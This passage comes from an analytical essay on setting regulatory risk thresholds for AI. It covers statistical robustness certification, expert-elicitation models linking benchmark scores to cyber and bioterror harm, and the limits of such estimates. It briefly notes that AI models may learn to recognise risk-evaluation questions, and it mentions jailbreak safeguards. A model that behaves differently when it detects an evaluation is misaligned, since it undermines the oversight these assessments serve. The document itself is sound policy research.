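The method's estimates have been accurate where researchers could check them. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, they were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. With random typing errors in text fed to a language model, the method estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. The formal guarantee did not apply in that test, however, because the figures did not follow a bell curve.

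That precision would be ample for a line at 95%. Levy and Perl's main example, however, is an automatic braking system with δ at one in a billion per hour, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that. The margin of error in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of inputs needed:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 1%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 images. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10^18, which no one could collect. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance and that the bound is conservative, but they don't calculate the sample size for their own example. They also compare a failure rate per hour with a probability per image, which would need a conversion. They describe the example as a proof of concept, and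 nobody has certified a working product this way.

A more basic limit is that the test starts with inputs the system already gets right. In the benefits example, it would exclude the 20 wrongly assessed applicants in the smaller group, and the software could earn a certificate for treating the other 80 consistently. RoMA therefore addresses Article 15's requirement for robustness but not its requirement for accuracy. Levy and Perl state that it doesn't cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range.

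Their division of labour is more valuable than their statistics, and it would work with simpler ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are surely right that no single number could suit every high-risk use, but δ can differ between uses. A medical regulator could decide that a melanoma tool may miss at most 10% of cases in any major group of patients. By the rule of three, a tool that missed none of 30 melanomas in a group would just meet that limit. At two cases per 1,000 people, ordinary screening would have to test about 15,000 people from each group to find 30, so in practice the regulator would have to assemble the cases from hospital records and keep them away from developers. That is a lot of work for one product type, and it would probably have to start well before August 2028.

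## Expert estimates that link test scores to the risk of harm

A regulator can check a melanoma detector against patients whose diagnoses are already known, but nobody can check how much damage criminals would do with a new AI model, because that damage lies in the future and depends on what the criminals and their victims do. Risk modellers therefore ask experts to estimate the quantities that can't be measured and to say how unsure they are. The aim is to include that uncertainty in the decision, whereas most of the thresholds described so far leave it out.

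### From a score to a probability

SaferAI, whose researchers scored the company frameworks, has done much of this work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in six steps.

The modellers first choose a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then split the scenario into factors that somebody can estimate separately. For a cyberattack, the basic formula is:

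yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the attacker's chances of getting into the network, avoiding detection, reaching the valuable data and so on. The third step is to use crime statistics and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. The fourth is to choose a test whose results are relevant to the factors.

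In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given test result. Each expert gives a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They then read each other's reasons, discuss them and estimate again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a decades-old procedure for collecting expert judgement. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

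Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times using different experts' ranges. The result is a probability distribution for the yearly damage, which a regulator can compare with a stated tolerance.

### Two experts and one limit

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four hospitals a year, and each successful attack costs $5 million (all numbers are invented). Without AI, 10% of attacks succeed, so the yearly damage is 200 × 10% × $5 million, or $100 million. The regulator will accept a new model if there is at most a 5% chance that it adds more than $100 million to the yearly damage. Adding that much would require a success rate above 20%.

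Two experts look at the model's test score and agree about everything except the new success rate.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 14% | 18% |
| 90% range | 11% to 18% | 12% to 27% |
| Added damage at the best guess | $40 million | $80 million |
| Chance of more than $100 million | about 1% | about 33% |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The chances are calculated assuming that the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve. The verdicts are opposite even though both best guesses are under the limit and the two ranges overlap. Expert B is somewhat more pessimistic and much less certain, and most of the risk is in the upper part of B's range.

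The regulator still has to combine the two experts' estimates. If it gives the experts equal weight, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 17% and the model fails. If it averages their best guesses, the added damage is $60 million and the model appears to pass. The method keeps the uncertainty only if whoever writes the final rule uses the whole distribution.

### Five experts on malware

A real exercise produced a wider split. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) studied one step of a criminal group's attack on a large American company, the creation and installation of malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

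The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. For each exercise, Cybench records how long the fastest human team needed, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five exercises and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. They invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and the table gives the final estimates of the other five, who had worked in two separate groups.

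| Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

The experts' average estimate for the hardest exercise is 58%, but every individual estimate is at least 12 percentage points away from it. Group A thought the model would add 45 to 50 points to the criminals' chance of success, and Group B thought it would add 13.

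The groups had the same information about the model. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, that writing real malware was a messier job with many connected parts, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A more precise Cybench score would not settle this disagreement, and the researchers conclude that building more exercises of the same kind won't help. They recommend studies that directly measure how much better people do with a model.

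Some of the agreement within each group may have come from the discussion. On the four-hour exercise, one member of Group A first answered 40%, then moved to 55% after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. With five people in two groups, grouping them differently might have changed the result. The study is good evidence that experts can interpret the same score very differently, but its estimates are a weak guide to the true chance of success.

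### Nine scenarios, one human panel

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole attacks. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws.

The availability of experts limited the work. The researchers approached 43 and recruited nine, who worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, because it had ten factors and five difficulty levels. The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited a larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, but they estimated the severity of broad kinds of harm over five years, which doesn't help a regulator interpret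 a particular test score.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some experts' stated ranges were also a better guide than others' to how much to trust them. Ideally, an expert far from the group average would give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

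For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional profiles as simulated experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the two panels' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

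The simulated panels also produced a strange result in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The reason given was that unreliable tools might get in the attackers' way. But the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Part of the apparent safety benefit therefore came from the shape of those ranges.

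Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In their models, attackers have full access to the AI and defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime.

### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

Estimating biological risk requires longer chains of guesses. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked what would follow if a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and if AI could also help them draft a satisfactory attack plan. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower estimate and from 0.15% to about 13% for the higher one.

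Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their median answers were close to Righetti's, but they had read his draft first, which probably moved their answers closer to his. On some factors, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The reviewers' typical uncertainty also grew along the chain, from about a factor of 10 for the number of people able to make a virus to 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the expected deaths.

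With uncertainty that wide, whether a regulator uses the median or the mean can determine whether a model is accepted. Righetti's central estimate after the change, the median of his simulations, is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their mean is about four times the median. A regulator with a limit of 30,000 expected deaths a year would then accept the model if it used the median but reject it if it used the mean.

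Righetti finds that his result meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths. The comparison is awkward because the definition describes the size of a harm, while his figure is an average that spreads the millions of deaths from an unlikely epidemic over many years without one. A usable risk tolerance needs both a size and a maximum probability. OpenAI's framework gives only a size, as does California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage).

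The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to match the team only after 2030. The institute then helped run the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

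Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 people about a similar event in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members and may have assumed more safeguards, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a regulator who had written 1.5% into a rule would have used a figure five times the second panel's median.

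### Forecasts that met a result

The second survey also provides a rare check on such estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they were published.

| Participants who finish the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
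| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a completion rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants with AI would have finished, but only four did. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

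The forecasters may have been less wrong about AI's relative effect. Their medians imply that AI multiplies success by about 2.3, which is within the trial's wide 95% interval. But the absolute level of success also matters in a risk model, because it multiplies every later factor.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The disappointing laboratory result changed their estimates only a little, which is reasonable if they thought later models would do better, but it also shows that they saw only a loose connection between the trial and the harm.

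### The weakest links

The EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such modelling should involve. Jackson and Murray, two of the lead authors, had each developed one of the methods discussed, which makes the paper's candid account of those methods' limits more credible.

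The participants' concerns suggest that estimating the model's factors from test results is one of the weakest steps. Benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and they provide little evidence of how often people would use it or with what effect. Experts estimate these by judgement, so a risk model can seem to be based on test data when it is mostly based on opinion.

Another weakness is that most current risk models treat the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose five factors are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Their product is uncertain by a factor of about 5 if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but by a factor of 32 if they all go in the same direction. Estimating how the factors depend on each other is laborious, since five factors form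 ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so participants thought many current risk models in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. This causes a problem specific to thresholds, because a lower bound above the tolerance is a good reason to act, but one below it doesn't show that the AI model's total risk is tolerable, which is what a developer would most like to use it for.

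Participants disagreed about how detailed the risk models should be. More detail can represent an attack more faithfully, but several doubted that the available data justified it. Some distrusted simulated experts as untested, while others wanted to pursue them because human experts are so scarce. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is circular, which will matter more if models learn to recognise such questions. The group did not settle how often to update a risk model, though most favoured doing so after a major release or a new kind of attack rather than on fixed dates.

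The hardest question they left open was what would count as validation. These models can't be checked against past events, as insurers check flood models, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Trials like Active Site's can check one link in a model at a time, and running more of them is probably the best use of the next research budget.

### What aviation can measure

Like AI risk estimates, safety estimates in other industries also rely on multiplication and expert judgement. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The US Reactor Safety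 Study of 1975 applied the same kind of reasoning to nuclear power stations, and nuclear regulators still ask experts for estimates where they lack data.

Engineers in those fields can test a pump or a valve thousands of times, and they know from the design which combinations of failures lead to disaster. AI risk modellers have no such list of combinations, and few measured rates for the steps that lead to harm. Criminals don't report their failed attacks, and companies often keep quiet about successful ones. As attackers adopt AI, it also gets harder to know what they could have done without it. Attackers, unlike equipment, can also look for ways around new safeguards.

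The AI industry could copy one part of aviation's system fairly cheaply. NASA collects reports of aviation incidents because companies hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. Reports to a similar body for AI would gradually replace some of the guesses, though they would not produce a limit of one in a billion.

### False precision

All this supports a serious objection to numerical estimates, which is that they can look more certain than they are. An official who reads that the risk is 1% may treat it as a measurement, and the figure will probably reach a minister without its range of 0.15% to 13%. Some workshop participants worried that elaborate models give a false sense of accuracy. On this view, a rough category such as "not ruled out" is more honest because it makes the uncertainty obvious.

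The reply is that the label depends on the same guesses. A company that declares a model below its threshold has made unwritten assumptions about how many attackers there are and how much the model would help them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a prediction that damage will rise tenfold can be publicly proved wrong, which is hard to do with a word like "significantly". The malware study supports them. Everyone in it thought that a model able to solve the hardest exercise would help criminals, so both groups could have agreed that it gave "meaningful assistance", even though one group's numerical estimate of that help was more than three times the other's.

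The reply seems right about what experts should write down, but officials will probably use it as the objection predicts. One compromise is to report risk in bands that each cover a factor of ten, as some researchers have proposed. Bands discourage people from arguing over decimals, but an estimate near the edge of a band can still fall on either side.

A regulator that adopts a numerical tolerance will have to specify the size of the harm, the period, the highest acceptable probability and how to combine estimates from experts who disagree. It should also control who sits on the panel. A developer that could choose its own experts would pick people who think like Group B, and would not need to distort any test results.

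These estimates are more reliable when they compare options. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It was 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Experts who disagree about both figures may still agree that these safeguards remove most of the added risk, and a regulator could require the safeguards on that basis without first deciding which risk estimate is right.
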